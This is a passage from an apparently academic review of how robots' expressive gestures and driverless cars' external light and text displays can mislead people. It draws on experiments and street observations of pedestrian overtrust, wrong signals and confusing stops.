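The argument about sad lamps concerns superficial states, but people can make both kinds of mistake about the same robot. The participant who thought Apple's lamp had no camera in its head underestimated what it could record. Nothing suggests that Apple meant to hide the camera, but someone who doesn't know it is there might undress in front of the lamp.

#### What the display implies

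A drooping head could mean that the robot is sad, that it has detected a failure or that it has given up. Only the first requires a feeling. In the experiments, people used words like "scared" and "curious" for robots, but the researchers had asked them to describe the robot's state, and their using such words doesn't show that they believed the robot had feelings.

Implications about ability are easier to test, and they can come from a robot's body as well as its gestures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, argues that a robot's appearance leads people to expect a certain level of ability and intelligence, and that they won't accept a robot that falls short. A humanlike hand, for example, encourages people to expect human dexterity. Sharkey and Sharkey also warn that a robot's appearance and behaviour can lead people to overestimate it. Brooks is mainly concerned with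 people's disappointment, but the greater danger is that they will rely on abilities the robot lacks before they discover its limits.

#### Whether the robot lacks what it displays

Hu and colleagues accept that robots don't experience emotions as humans do. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, goes further and insists that "simulated feeling is never feeling". She worries that a robot that cries or expresses concern tricks people into thinking the relationship is mutual.

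Danaher disagrees. He points out that we can't observe other people's feelings directly either, so we judge them by behaviour. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, he argues, that person is justified in treating the care as genuine. He calls this view *ethical behaviourism*. It concerns what evidence we should use to decide how to treat a robot, and leaves open what, if anything, the robot feels.

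Even if this is right, it doesn't justify trusting a single gesture. Danaher says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see, and that people should check whether its gaze follows them around the room or whether it can describe their clothes. A friend of the robot has time to check these things, but a bystander may see the robot glance only once.

The argument also works less well for abilities than for feelings. Danaher relies on behaviour because feelings are private, but engineers can test whether a robot's sensors detect people in poor light or behind it. If the tests show that the robot misses people, a friendly glance is no reason to doubt the results.

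#### Whether people act on it

There is surprisingly little evidence on how a robot's displays of feeling affect what people do. Kwon and colleagues' participants said they wanted to help the robot that showed its attempts, but none of them had to. Topoglu and colleagues did observe behaviour, but the men changed their decisions after hearing Pepper's arguments, so they could have done this without believing the robot had feelings. In other experiments, people followed a plainly faulty robot, but that doesn't show that a display of feeling was the reason.

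One participant said that without the lamp's playfulness, they might have found its reminder to drink annoying instead of welcome. Hu and colleagues conclude that expressive movement makes interruptions more acceptable. This is harmless when the lamp is offering water, but the same movement could make people more receptive to a suggestion to buy something.

Danaher therefore recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for another man and the woman who receives them falls in love with the wrong person. A lamp that droops when its owner cancels a subscription would raise this question even if nobody believed the lamp was unhappy.

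### Conventions and control states

Defenders of expressive robots can reply that people treat the display as a convention. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, as Danaher summarises them, argue that emotional cues help people and robots to coordinate, and should be judged by how well they do this. People respond to the cues automatically, without first forming a belief about the robot's inner life, so the response doesn't depend on a false belief. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, similarly uses stage magic and performance, where illusions aren't normally considered fraud, to analyse the illusions created by speaking machines and computer games.

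This reply works well for a lamp that dances to music, because its owner knows it is a machine and can enjoy the performance. But people at a magic show have chosen to attend, and they stay in their seats. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot hasn't agreed to watch a performance and may not know it is one. Conventions also have to be learned. People read the same light on the robot with a turn signal in opposite ways.

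An automatic response can be dangerous even if it involves no false belief. For example, a robot's friendly tilt of the head could make someone step too close without thinking, whatever they believe about its feelings.

A stronger defence is that a display can inform people if it depends on something real in the robot's controller. Suppose an arm fails one grasp in five, and it hesitates before 80% of the grasps that will fail but only 10% of those that will succeed. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees it hesitate should expect failure with probability

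$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.67$$

If the arm doesn't hesitate before a grasp, the chance of failure is only about 5%. Now suppose a designer finds hesitation endearing and makes the arm hesitate at random before 80% of grasps. The chance of failure is then 20% whether it hesitates or not. A video of a single hesitation could look the same in both cases, and viewers would presumably like the two robots equally well. To tell the robots apart, researchers would have to compare each one's hesitations with its results over many grasps.

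The arm's display of confidence can only be as good as the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty. Bector and colleagues hope to base the arm's movements on such estimates from learned vision models. But a model can give a wrong answer with a low estimate of uncertainty. The arm would then move in confidently just when people should be wary of it, and might mislead them more than an arm that never expressed confidence.

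A display can reflect a real state and still be partly false. When Kwon and colleagues' robot raises its elbow over a heavy cup, its planner already treats the hand as unable to move and is calculating how to show this, so the robot is no longer trying to lift the cup. The strain is staged, but people who watched it had a more accurate idea of what was wrong. It seems harsh to call this deception if the fact they rely on is true.

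### Eyes that show heading but do not see

Eyes on a robot's screen can inform and mislead people at the same time. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) tested a Sawyer industrial robot whose screen showed cartoonlike eyes, arrows or neither. The robot's arm moved to one of six coloured squares, and participants used a tablet to pick the square they expected as quickly as they could. The eyes or arrows indicated the correct square one second before the arm started moving. In two experiments with 42 participants each, reliable eyes helped people look at the right square sooner and predict the movement faster than with no cue.

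These eyes are drawings, and the robot can't see through them. But they did show people where the arm was going, so the defence based on control states applies. The participants also knew what the eyes meant, because the researchers had explained it and shown them examples. In an earlier experiment without the explanation, the eyes drew people's attention to the target but didn't speed up their predictions. Conventions like this appear to work better when people know what they mean.

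The critics' argument applies to another implication of the robot's eyes, that the robot can see what they point at. Suppose a worker reaches towards the blue square and the robot's eyes turn to it as well. She may conclude that the robot has seen her hand and will stop, when its eyes turned only because its arm is going there. The eyes correctly show the robot's next action but mislead her about what it can sense, and her mistake is more dangerous because the arm really is heading for her hand. The experiments couldn't reveal this mistake, because participants sat across two tables from the robot with their chins on a rest and could predict its target without considering whether it could see them.

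Asking people whether they trust a robot wouldn't necessarily reveal whether its expressions have deceived them. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* reports that trust didn't differ significantly between people who saw eyes, arrows or no cue. It would be better to ask people whether the robot would stop for a hand in its path.

An arrow is less likely than eyes to suggest that the robot can see, so it may be the safer choice where it directs attention equally well. Arrows were less effective than eyes in the earlier experiment, but research on human attention has sometimes found no difference. If designers use eyes, they could have them look at a person only when the robot's sensors have detected that person. Eye contact would then accurately signal detection, but people would still need to know that it doesn't guarantee the robot will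 stop.

### A sad gesture after a failed grasp

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup, closes its gripper on nothing and lowers its head. Hu and colleagues use the same gesture to make their lamp look sad. Turkle would consider the gesture false because there is no sadness behind it. A defender could answer that it truthfully and usefully shows that the robot has detected that it missed.

This is true only if the robot has checked whether it has the cup. If its controller lowers the head whenever a sensor detects an empty gripper, the gesture corresponds to a real event. But if the sensor sometimes fails to detect an empty gripper, people who have learned to look for the gesture may take its absence as proof that the robot has the cup.

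Takayama and colleagues' robot showed that reacting to its own failure can also make a robot seem smarter. But in the out-of-reach task, the lamp didn't seem significantly more intelligent when it shook its head. It announced the error aloud whether or not it shook its head, so the gesture may have added little useful information.

The bigger risk is that someone will misjudge what the robot will do next. A person who slumps after dropping a cup has usually stopped trying for the moment, so when a robot slumps, an onlooker may reach in to pick up the cup. If the robot's controller makes it try again two seconds later, its arm and the onlooker's hand will reach the cup at the same time. The slump led to a false prediction even though the robot had detected its failure and the onlooker may never have believed that it was sad.

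Designers could prevent this by making the arm stay still while its head is down and raise its head clearly before it tries again. They could also have it say "Missed. Trying again". If they kept the sad gesture as well, they would need to check that it didn't still make people reach in.

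## Experiments in which the robot's signal is wrong

When a robot does what it signals, researchers can't tell whether people are following the signal or the movement. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people walked up to a virtual street as a driverless car approached with a display on its front. A green figure meant the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. In the 207 runs with a correct display, everyone crossed at the green figure and waited at the yellow hand, but they could have done the same by watching only the car.

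Researchers have to make the signal wrong to separate the two. This is also the most direct test of overtrust, because relying on a signal that is always right isn't a mistake. Cohen and colleagues put contradictory signals into some of their clips of Spot, but a viewer who believes the wrong signal only picks the wrong answer from a list. Most of these experiments instead use driverless cars with external displays in a simulator, where a person who believes the wrong signal steps into a virtual road and the car can fail to brake without hurting anyone.

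### A car that lights up and drives on

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 60 people at the University of Leeds. Projectors turned a nine-by-four-metre room into a single-lane street, where participants could walk freely and see their own bodies. Each person decided 50 times whether to cross in front of a car that came round a blind corner at 48 kilometres an hour. A thick white band of light around the car pulsed to show that it was giving way.

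In each block of 12 trials, the car's light was on in six, and the car yielded in all of them. The light was off in the other six, and the car yielded in two and drove on in four. People were also told in the consent form that the light meant the car was yielding.

The first failure came after 36 trials. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed. Of the 53 people whose results the researchers analysed, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. The researchers had excluded seven others for repeatedly walking in front of cars that weren't stopping.

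The light made a large difference. Each person had already had 12 encounters with an unlit car that drove on, and the paper mentions only four of these encounters, less than 1%, in which someone was on the road as the car passed.

Some people had walked more than a metre into the road, and the virtual car hit them. A car in the middle of the lane would have missed someone who had taken only one step off the kerb, because the lane was 4.2 metres wide and the car 1.9.

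#### Did people ignore the car's speed?

Kaleefathullah and colleagues conclude that about a third of the participants relied on the light and at first neglected the car's movement. Most people walked to the edge of the road and stopped. The others began crossing as soon as the light appeared and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing.

This explanation is plausible because a bright light is much easier to see than a change in speed. Someone has to watch an approaching car for a while to tell that it is braking. But the researchers didn't record where people looked, so some may have watched the car and expected it to brake at any moment.

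That would have been a sensible expectation for half the participants. In their ordinary trials, the light had come on one second before the car began to brake, so they had already seen the car at full speed with its light on. The second group had not, because in their trials the light had come on one second after braking began. If people in the second group had been checking the car's speed, they should have been harder to fool. Yet 9 of the 25 were on the road, compared with 10 of the 28 in the first group, which suggests that few people in either group were checking.

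The comparison between the groups is confounded, though. In the failure trial, the light came on at the same distance for everyone. The speeds and braking distances imply that the early-light group was used to seeing it come on at roughly 46 or 56 metres, and the late-light group at about 21 or 31. The late-light group therefore saw the light come on further away than usual, which may have made crossing seem safer.

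It seems fair to call this overtrust, because the car was visibly not slowing down in the failure trial. However, the light had been right every time before that, and the researchers had told people what it meant. The simulator also had no sound, which made it harder to notice that the car wasn't slowing. The researchers had brightened the light after people overlooked it in pilot tests. A fainter light on a real car might mislead fewer people, but fewer would also benefit from it when it was right.

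### When people go by the movement instead

In Holländer and colleagues' experiment, nine of the participants saw one wrong display, in the ninth of 12 runs, and all nine waited instead of stepping out. For some, the green figure appeared and the car drove on, and for others the yellow hand appeared and the car stopped.

The people who saw the green figure therefore went by the car's movement, while those who saw the yellow hand went by the display, even though the car in front of them was stationary. People waited if either cue gave them a reason to, which is the safest way to respond when the two conflict.

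This doesn't really conflict with the result from Leeds. Only four or five people saw the dangerous combination of a green figure and a car that drove on. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, the chance that none of them did would still be between one in nine and one in six. They also had more time to notice the mistake, since the car appeared 39 metres away and travelled at only 30 kilometres an hour.

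Several other studies have found that people take both the signal and the movement into account. Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, showed 149 people online a small and a large driverless vehicle in a space shared with pedestrians. In some encounters, a changing light indicated that the vehicle would yield, but it didn't. People still felt safer with this light than with a steady light or none. Lau and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dey and colleagues with a real vehicle. When the vehicle's light contradicted its movement, people's willingness to cross depended mainly on the movement. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* (2022) concludes that when a car's display malfunctioned, participants considered the car's movement as well as the display, and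 changed their assessment of the display accordingly.

A wrong light can evidently make people feel safer without making all of them cross. Whether they cross probably depends on how clearly the vehicle's movement contradicts the light and how long they have to notice. People rating an encounter online have plenty of time and aren't actually crossing a road, so their answers may overstate how careful they would be at the kerb.

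### What people do after a failure

Participants in Leeds experienced a second failure after another 12 ordinary trials. This time only 5 of the 53 were on the road when the car passed, all from the group for which the light normally came on late.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to be more dangerous. They suggest that people used to it had learned from the first failure to wait and check that the car was slowing. People used to the late light had less time to check and still benefit from the signal. The unfamiliar distance at which the light came on might also explain the difference, and the researchers say the result needs replicating.

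Trust fell sharply during the failures, to between 1.6 and 2.4 out of 10, and then recovered almost at once, though not completely in the early-light group. People in both groups also stepped into the road later than they had before the first failure, even when the car was giving way. The quick recovery in the ratings therefore understates how much people had learned.

Holländer and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery, but less lasting caution. Seven of the nine people hesitated in the ninth run, when the display was wrong, and hardly anyone did in the next three. Afterwards, seven of the nine said the car had behaved as they expected. The researchers also report significant differences between the two groups in how safe people felt and how much confidence they had in the car, and they attribute these differences to the malfunction. But the group that saw the malfunction gave higher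 ratings on average over all 12 runs, so the drop in the ninth run is better evidence that the malfunction had an effect.

People may reasonably regain trust in a display soon after it gives a wrong signal. A display that has been right 18 times out of 19 is still usually right and can still be useful. But a one-in-19 chance of walking in front of a moving car is far too high, so people should keep checking the car's speed however much they trust the display.

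#### Following a robot out of a building

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues found that people followed a robot during a staged fire even after it had made mistakes. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way, for example by going into the wrong room first. While the participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, and a fire alarm went off. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the door the participant had used to enter.

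All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it go wrong a few minutes earlier. In smaller exploratory tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still didn't leave the way they had come in, though they didn't necessarily all go into the dark room.

One objection is that people were trusting the experimenters. They knew they were in a university study, and a university was unlikely to let a robot lead them into a real fire. They may also have assumed that whoever put an emergency robot in the building had checked its directions. Following it to an unfamiliar exit wasn't obviously dangerous either, since buildings often have emergency exits that visitors don't know about.

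The objection weakens the claim that people trusted this particular robot, but it doesn't make their behaviour harmless. People who meet a robot in a hospital or an airport may also assume, perhaps wrongly, that someone responsible has tested it. Researchers could find out how much of the trust was in the experimenters by varying who seems to have supplied the robot while keeping its behaviour the same.

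People don't always overlook a robot's mistakes. In a later study, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people went through a virtual maze twice and chose each time whether to use a robot as a guide. When the robot guided them badly, the trust they reported fell by about half, and people who trusted it less were less likely to use it again. The smoke and alarm in the earlier experiment may have left people less time to think about what they had seen, or the physical robot may have seemed more official than one on a screen.

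### A true signal meant for someone else

The light in Leeds was wrong, but a display can also mislead people when it works as its designers intended. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might light up because it is stopping for another pedestrian further down the road. Someone nearer the car could think the signal is meant for them and step out in front of it.

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, tested a similar case. Thirty people in virtual-reality headsets stood beside a road with a red traffic light 34 metres further on. After one car had passed, a second began to slow down. In 80% of trials it was stopping for the pedestrian, and in the other 20% it was braking more gently to join the queue at the light. The car used a slowly pulsing light band, flashing headlights or no signal at all. Both signals started when the car began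 to brake, whether it was stopping for the pedestrian or the queue, and nobody told participants what they meant.

People always crossed when the car was stopping for them. They also crossed in more than half the trials in which it was slowing for the traffic light, with or without a display. Most of these crossings began while the car was about 40 metres away, before people could have learned much from its braking. To see how people judged the braking, Lee and colleagues looked at crossings that began when the car was 6 to 39 metres away.

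| | No display | Light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopping for the pedestrian | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car slowing for the traffic light | 11% | 7% | 17% |

In this range, people crossed at least twice as often when the car was stopping for them, so they could partly tell the two kinds of braking apart. Flashing headlights made them about one and a half times as likely to cross as no display, whether or not the car was stopping for them. Because the headlights flashed the same way in both cases, they couldn't help people distinguish a safe crossing from a dangerous one.

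Many British drivers flash their headlights to let someone go first. Lee and colleagues found that this familiar signal led to more collisions than the unfamiliar light band. Designers often prefer familiar signals, but when a signal is wrong, people act on it more readily if it is familiar. Participants became more cautious over the 90 trials and relied less on the display alone.

#### The next lane

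On a road with more than one lane, a display can be right about its own car and still mislead people about another. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people cross a virtual street while driverless cars approached in two lanes at 14 kilometres an hour. The cars gave way in only one of the lanes. Some cars displayed instructions to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some had no display.

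Ye and colleagues tracked participants' eyes. They counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the cars that weren't giving way and waiting for them, compared with trials in which the cars that gave way had no display.

| Display on the car giving way | Display on the other car | Misled when the near car gave way | Misled when the far car gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
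| "Walk" | None | 42% | 53% |
| "Braking" | None | 16% | 11% |
| "Walk" | "Stop" | 4% | 47% |
| "Walk" | "Driving" | 4% | 9% |
| "Braking" | "Stop" | 31% | 11% |
| "Braking" | "Driving" | 29% | 7% |

(The paper's text attributes the 47% to a different pair of displays, but its table and statistical model both support the pair given here.)

When only the car giving way had a display, "Walk" misled people far more often than "Braking". This is probably because "Braking" describes one car, while "Walk" sounds like permission to cross the whole road. Even if the car displaying "Walk" stops, the pedestrian still has to get past the cars in the other lane.

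Putting displays on both cars didn't consistently solve the problem. When the far car displayed "Walk", "Driving" on the near car helped, but "Stop" hardly did. Perhaps people who saw two contradictory instructions couldn't tell which one to obey, whereas "Driving" could only refer to the car that displayed it. But this doesn't explain why "Braking" on the near car misled more people when the far car also had a display. The results support a warning about "Walk" more strongly than any particular combination of displays.

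Being misled in this sense predicted danger, though it didn't always lead to it, since a person can glance briefly at a slow car and still judge it correctly. Ye and colleagues counted a conflict as serious if a car reached the crossing point less than 1.5 seconds after the person had left it. In their model, the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane were about five times as high for people misled by the far car's display. The odds of one in the far lane were about 2.4 times as high for people misled by the near car's display.

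People who trusted the displays more also had more serious conflicts in the near lane, while people who said they understood them better had fewer. Participants rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions of what the car was doing. Designers who relied on these ratings would choose the instructions, which misled more people when they appeared on their own. The sample wasn't typical of pedestrians, since everyone was in their twenties and 35 of the 45 studied or worked in transport, but people with less knowledge of traffic seem unlikely to do better.

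#### Several kinds of road user

Drivers and cyclists also see a car's display. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) put 40 people in virtual reality and had each of them act as a pedestrian, a driver (with a steering wheel and pedals) and a cyclist (on a stationary bicycle). The driverless car had a light band on all four sides that blinked when the car was giving way, but nobody explained the light to the participants.

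With the light, people in every role felt safer and found the encounter less mentally demanding. Their trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, which would make displays easier to standardise.

The effects on behaviour were less consistent. Drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner with the light, but cyclists entered it 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians' timing didn't change significantly. Cyclists may have slowed down to work out what the light meant, although they had the right of way and the car was stopping for them. They also looked at the car more in some of the scenarios with the light.

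The car gave way in every trial, so the higher trust was justified, and the experiment couldn't have detected overtrust. The car was also always stopping for the participant. At a real junction, a driver, a cyclist and a pedestrian might see the same light and each conclude that the car was waiting for them. In some of Colley and colleagues' driving scenarios, the car waited, as its light indicated, but cyclists beside it rode on across the participant's path, and the light gave no information about them.

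### What displays do when they are right

Displays have benefits. People in Leeds stepped out sooner when a car that was giving way had its light on, and found the car easier to understand. In Ye and colleagues' study of a two-lane street, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds when no car had a display. A display on the near car alone reduced this to 8.9 seconds if it described the car's behaviour and 7.6 seconds if it gave an instruction. With displays on cars in both lanes, however, people waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, longer than with none.

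People also say they want displays. Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, asked 153 people online how they would cross in front of a driverless car, first without a display and then with one. The display combined text, a walking figure, a speedometer, a label and a speaker. Of the participants, 84% thought it would make the car's intention easier to understand, and 88% would prefer a car that had one.

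But the number who said they would cross as soon as they saw the car rose from 1 to 13. People who cross that early are unlikely to have read the display, so its mere presence may have persuaded a few of them that the car was safe. However, these were answers to a written scenario, and everyone considered the version with a display second, after the researchers had explained the display's purpose.

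Faster crossing can also leave less room for error. In Ye and colleagues' study, the average time between a person leaving the near lane and a car arriving there was 2.6 seconds without displays. It fell to between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds when one lane had displays, and to as little as 1.2 seconds when the two lanes had different kinds of displays. Shorter margins are acceptable if people choose them knowing what the cars will do, but dangerous if they wrongly assume that the cars will stop.

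### When a helpful signal becomes a hazard

A signal saves people time by letting them act before the robot's movement would have convinced them, which means they act before they can check whether the signal is right. In Leeds, a car that failed to stop reached the crossing point 2.8 seconds after its light came on. Crossing the lane takes three seconds at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, so someone who set off the moment the light appeared could not have reached the other side before the car arrived. If they had waited one second to see whether the car was slowing, a correct signal would still have saved them some time.

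Making the signal more reliable doesn't remove this danger if it also makes people stop checking. Suppose a display is wrong once in 1,000 encounters, and 36% of people step out when it is wrong. Someone will step in front of a moving car about once in 2,800 encounters. If another display is wrong ten times as often, but people have learned to check and only 3% step out, this will happen about once in 3,300 encounters. A low error rate alone therefore doesn't show that a display is safe. Designers also need to know what people do when it fails, and they can only learn that by staging failures after people have got used to it working.

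The consequences of a wrong signal depend on the type of error. When Holländer and colleagues' car showed a yellow hand but stopped, people waited unnecessarily and lost a few seconds. A car that showed a green figure but kept driving could kill someone. If a robot's controller can't determine whether the robot will stop, leaving the signal off is therefore safer, provided that people don't interpret a missing signal as permission to go.

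An instruction can also be wrong even if the robot does exactly what its controller intends. "Walk" is good advice only if the person's whole route is clear, whereas "Stopping" describes only the robot and so is true for everyone who can see it. Marcus and colleagues note that Habibovic and colleagues advise against telling pedestrians what to do, because a car may not have detected something else that makes crossing unsafe. The same problem arises if a warehouse robot stops and waves a worker through while a forklift approaches from behind the robot.

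These experiments don't cover missing warnings. A worker who hears Digit 5's alert before every movement, for example, may come to assume that the robot will stay still while it is silent. If an alert then fails to sound, she will have no false signal to compare with the robot's movement, and she may already have turned her back.

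## Observations of robots in streets and workplaces

Robots in everyday use can also mislead people, often through movements that nobody designed as signals. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied such movements in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. Enthusiasts had filmed the videos from the back seat while testing self-driving cars.

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes an encounter caught on video. A family of four on a residential street in the United States stood at the kerb, hoping to cross where there was no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approached and slowed down, and the two adults waved it on. Instead, it stopped right next to them for 11 seconds. The family started to cross, the car started to move, and they jumped back onto the pavement. The person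 in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

### A stop that looked like an offer

The family behaved sensibly by the usual conventions. A driver who slows down near people at the kerb is often offering to let them cross, and the adults declined by waving. When a driver stops anyway and waits, most people would conclude that the driver insists, so the family went.

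But the car's software had probably stopped it because people were standing close to the road. The stop wasn't an offer to let them cross. The video can't show why the car set off again when it did. The software may not have recognised the wave, or it may have taken 11 seconds to respond to it. Brown favours the first explanation, that such cars don't understand people's signals. In either case, the family misread the car's intent confidently enough to step into the road.

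A passenger apologised from the back seat, so the family at least knew what had gone wrong. When a driverless taxi is empty, there is nobody on board to explain what happened.

*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) reports that the cars most often responded to anything unusual by halting. They halted when a traffic cone was slightly out of place, or when another driver was slow to enter a junction. Other road users draw conclusions from a stop, even though engineers may regard it as the neutral choice in uncertain situations.

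Self-driving cars have particular trouble at four-way junctions, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes self-driving cars that pull up, stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they move at the same moment as another car, then stop again. Human drivers react to a slight movement or slowing within a fraction of a second, so they read a long pause as giving way and a false start as a change of mind.

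Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown, filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding on them and found that their sudden halts confused people in the same way. She argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so a vehicle can't withdraw from an encounter by standing still. If people make room for it, she says, it should move promptly.

Brown and his colleagues suggest that designers work with five elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Human drivers already combine these when they stop well short of a line to let people cross, or roll forward slowly to show that they are about to go. Stopping several metres before the family would have signalled more clearly that they could cross, while continuing to roll would not have signalled this at all. Such movements only help if the car's controller has settled on an action. Until it has, the car has no clear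 intent to show, and any movement that suggests one may mislead people.

### Cars that don't stop, and cars that change

People can't simply assume that self-driving cars will stop for them. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo robotaxis driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing on his street in San Francisco. Fowler would step onto the crossing, look at the car and wait to see what it did. This is one person's experience on one street, but someone who expected every robotaxi to stop would have been in danger there.

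A fleet's behaviour can also change. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a police sergeant in San Bruno, California, recalls that he and his partner were discussing how Waymos were starting to drive more like humans when one made a U-turn in front of them, despite a sign forbidding it. Waymos have also reportedly rolled through stop signs, although the company says it designs its cars to stop fully.

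More humanlike driving may make robotaxis easier for strangers to read, but it could make them harder to read for people who already know them. A resident who has spent two years watching robotaxis wait patiently has good evidence about how they behave. If the company then changes the software, that evidence may no longer hold, and the car may look the same as before, giving her no visible warning.

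### How people make way for delivery robots

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) followed delivery robots made by Starship Technologies. The robots are knee-high boxes on six wheels and weigh about 35 kilograms. The researchers filmed about 12 hours of video over three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England, and took notes for a week in Tallinn, Estonia. They ordered deliveries themselves and followed those robots from start to finish, and also followed others they came across.

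Most people hardly seemed to notice the robots, yet many made room for them. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Someone caught between a robot and another post turned sideways and lifted their bag out of the way. A restaurant worker taking a delivery was about to put a traffic cone in front of an open basement door when a robot approached. He pulled his trolley in and waited while the robot turned right, briefly left and then right again. He then pulled the trolley in further and went back to his cones.

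Pelikan and colleagues use the term *accommodation work* for what people do to make room for a robot. Because of this work, a robot can complete a delivery smoothly even when people can't tell what it will do next. The restaurant worker who moved his trolley out of the way in time didn't need to know which way the robot would turn. A company that counted only completed deliveries and collisions would credit the robot for the worker's effort.

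People may also make way for reasons that have little to do with predicting the robot. A press article reposted as ISPR's *MASA presence* (2026) quotes a professor, Sundar, as saying that people are automatically polite to computers, even though they deny it when asked. It also reports that companies such as Avride and Coco Robotics make their delivery robots look cute so that people won't attack them. Some of the people in England may have been polite in this sense, while others may have treated the robot as a moving obstacle, but their paths alone aren't enough to tell which. Marohn recorded 25 observations of pedestrians meeting pavement robots in West Hollywood, looking at whether they veered, stopped or changed speed, and calls the findings preliminary.

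#### When making way goes wrong

A window cleaner in one of the English videos saw a robot coming, stopped work and stood aside. The robot seemed to slow down, perhaps because the path was narrow, whereas a pedestrian would probably have hurried through. The cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave the robot a little kick.

The full sequence shows that the man tried to help the robot before he kicked it, though a photograph of the kick alone would look like abuse. He had wrongly expected the robot to respond as a person would, but the mistake delayed him by only a few seconds.

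Another pedestrian came closer to getting hurt. They were walking behind a robot at the same speed when it drove over some markings on the ground and braked so hard that its back wheels left the pavement. The pedestrian stopped just in time, with one arm out for balance. The robot had no visible obstacle in its way. When it moved off, the pedestrian seemed about to overtake it on the left, but the robot stopped again at a crossing and the pedestrian walked away to the right.

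Pelikan and colleagues saw many such incidents and experienced some themselves. They describe the robot's movement as illegible and point out that its routines for avoiding obstacles had made the robot itself an obstacle.

A more expressive robot probably could not have prevented this. If the robot braked because it suddenly mistook the markings for an obstacle, it had not planned to stop and so could not have given a warning beforehand. Better detection would reduce false stops, and gentler braking would give people behind the robot more time to react. Either would probably help more than a new signal. A robot could, however, signal a planned stop, such as the one at the crossing, well in advance.

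### Cars with a hidden driver

Researchers can stage encounters with a seemingly self-driving car on a real road by hiding the driver. In *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), the driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat. The car had sensors on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". The researchers filmed 67 people who encountered it on the Stanford campus, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle, and interviewed 30 of them. Of these, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

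Most people walked in front of the car as they would in front of any other. On the second day, the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly started again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers wanted to imitate a car that doesn't detect pedestrians reliably.

This sequence of stopping and starting confused people, as it did the family at the kerb. One person stopped and waited because, they told interviewers, "while I was trying to cross it intended to start". People slowed down and looked repeatedly for a driver. Only two of the 67 clearly walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it.

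Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that designers can expect most pedestrians to behave normally and may not need lights or a robotic face to replace the driver's gaze. Observations from the first day support this for a car that slows and stops clearly. Those from the second day suggest that people look for a driver when the car's movement stops making sense, and a driverless car can't provide that cue. Two people walked around the restarting car, but the researchers don't report how many encountered it, so the rate is unknown.

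*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), which included a hidden-driver study of 130 people in the Netherlands, found that pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met a car that appeared to have no driver.

### Displays on real roads

*Did It See Me?* (Clamann, 2017) describes a road experiment with two displays on the front of a vehicle. One advised pedestrians whether to walk, and the other showed information about the vehicle. Neither had a statistically significant effect on how long people took to decide whether to cross.

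Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, tested three displays on a car with a hidden driver on a university campus in Nottingham. The displays were a face that smiled and announced "I am giving way", a picture of a car with the words "giving way", and a strip of light that moved from side to side like an eye and blinked. They also drove the car without a display. They analysed video of 520 pedestrians and received 64 survey responses, 43 of them from people who had been waiting to cross.

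| | Clamann | Large and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the display | 76% | 40% before deciding to cross |
| Said it influenced their decision | 12% | 23% |
| Named it as the main information they used | 4% | 16% |

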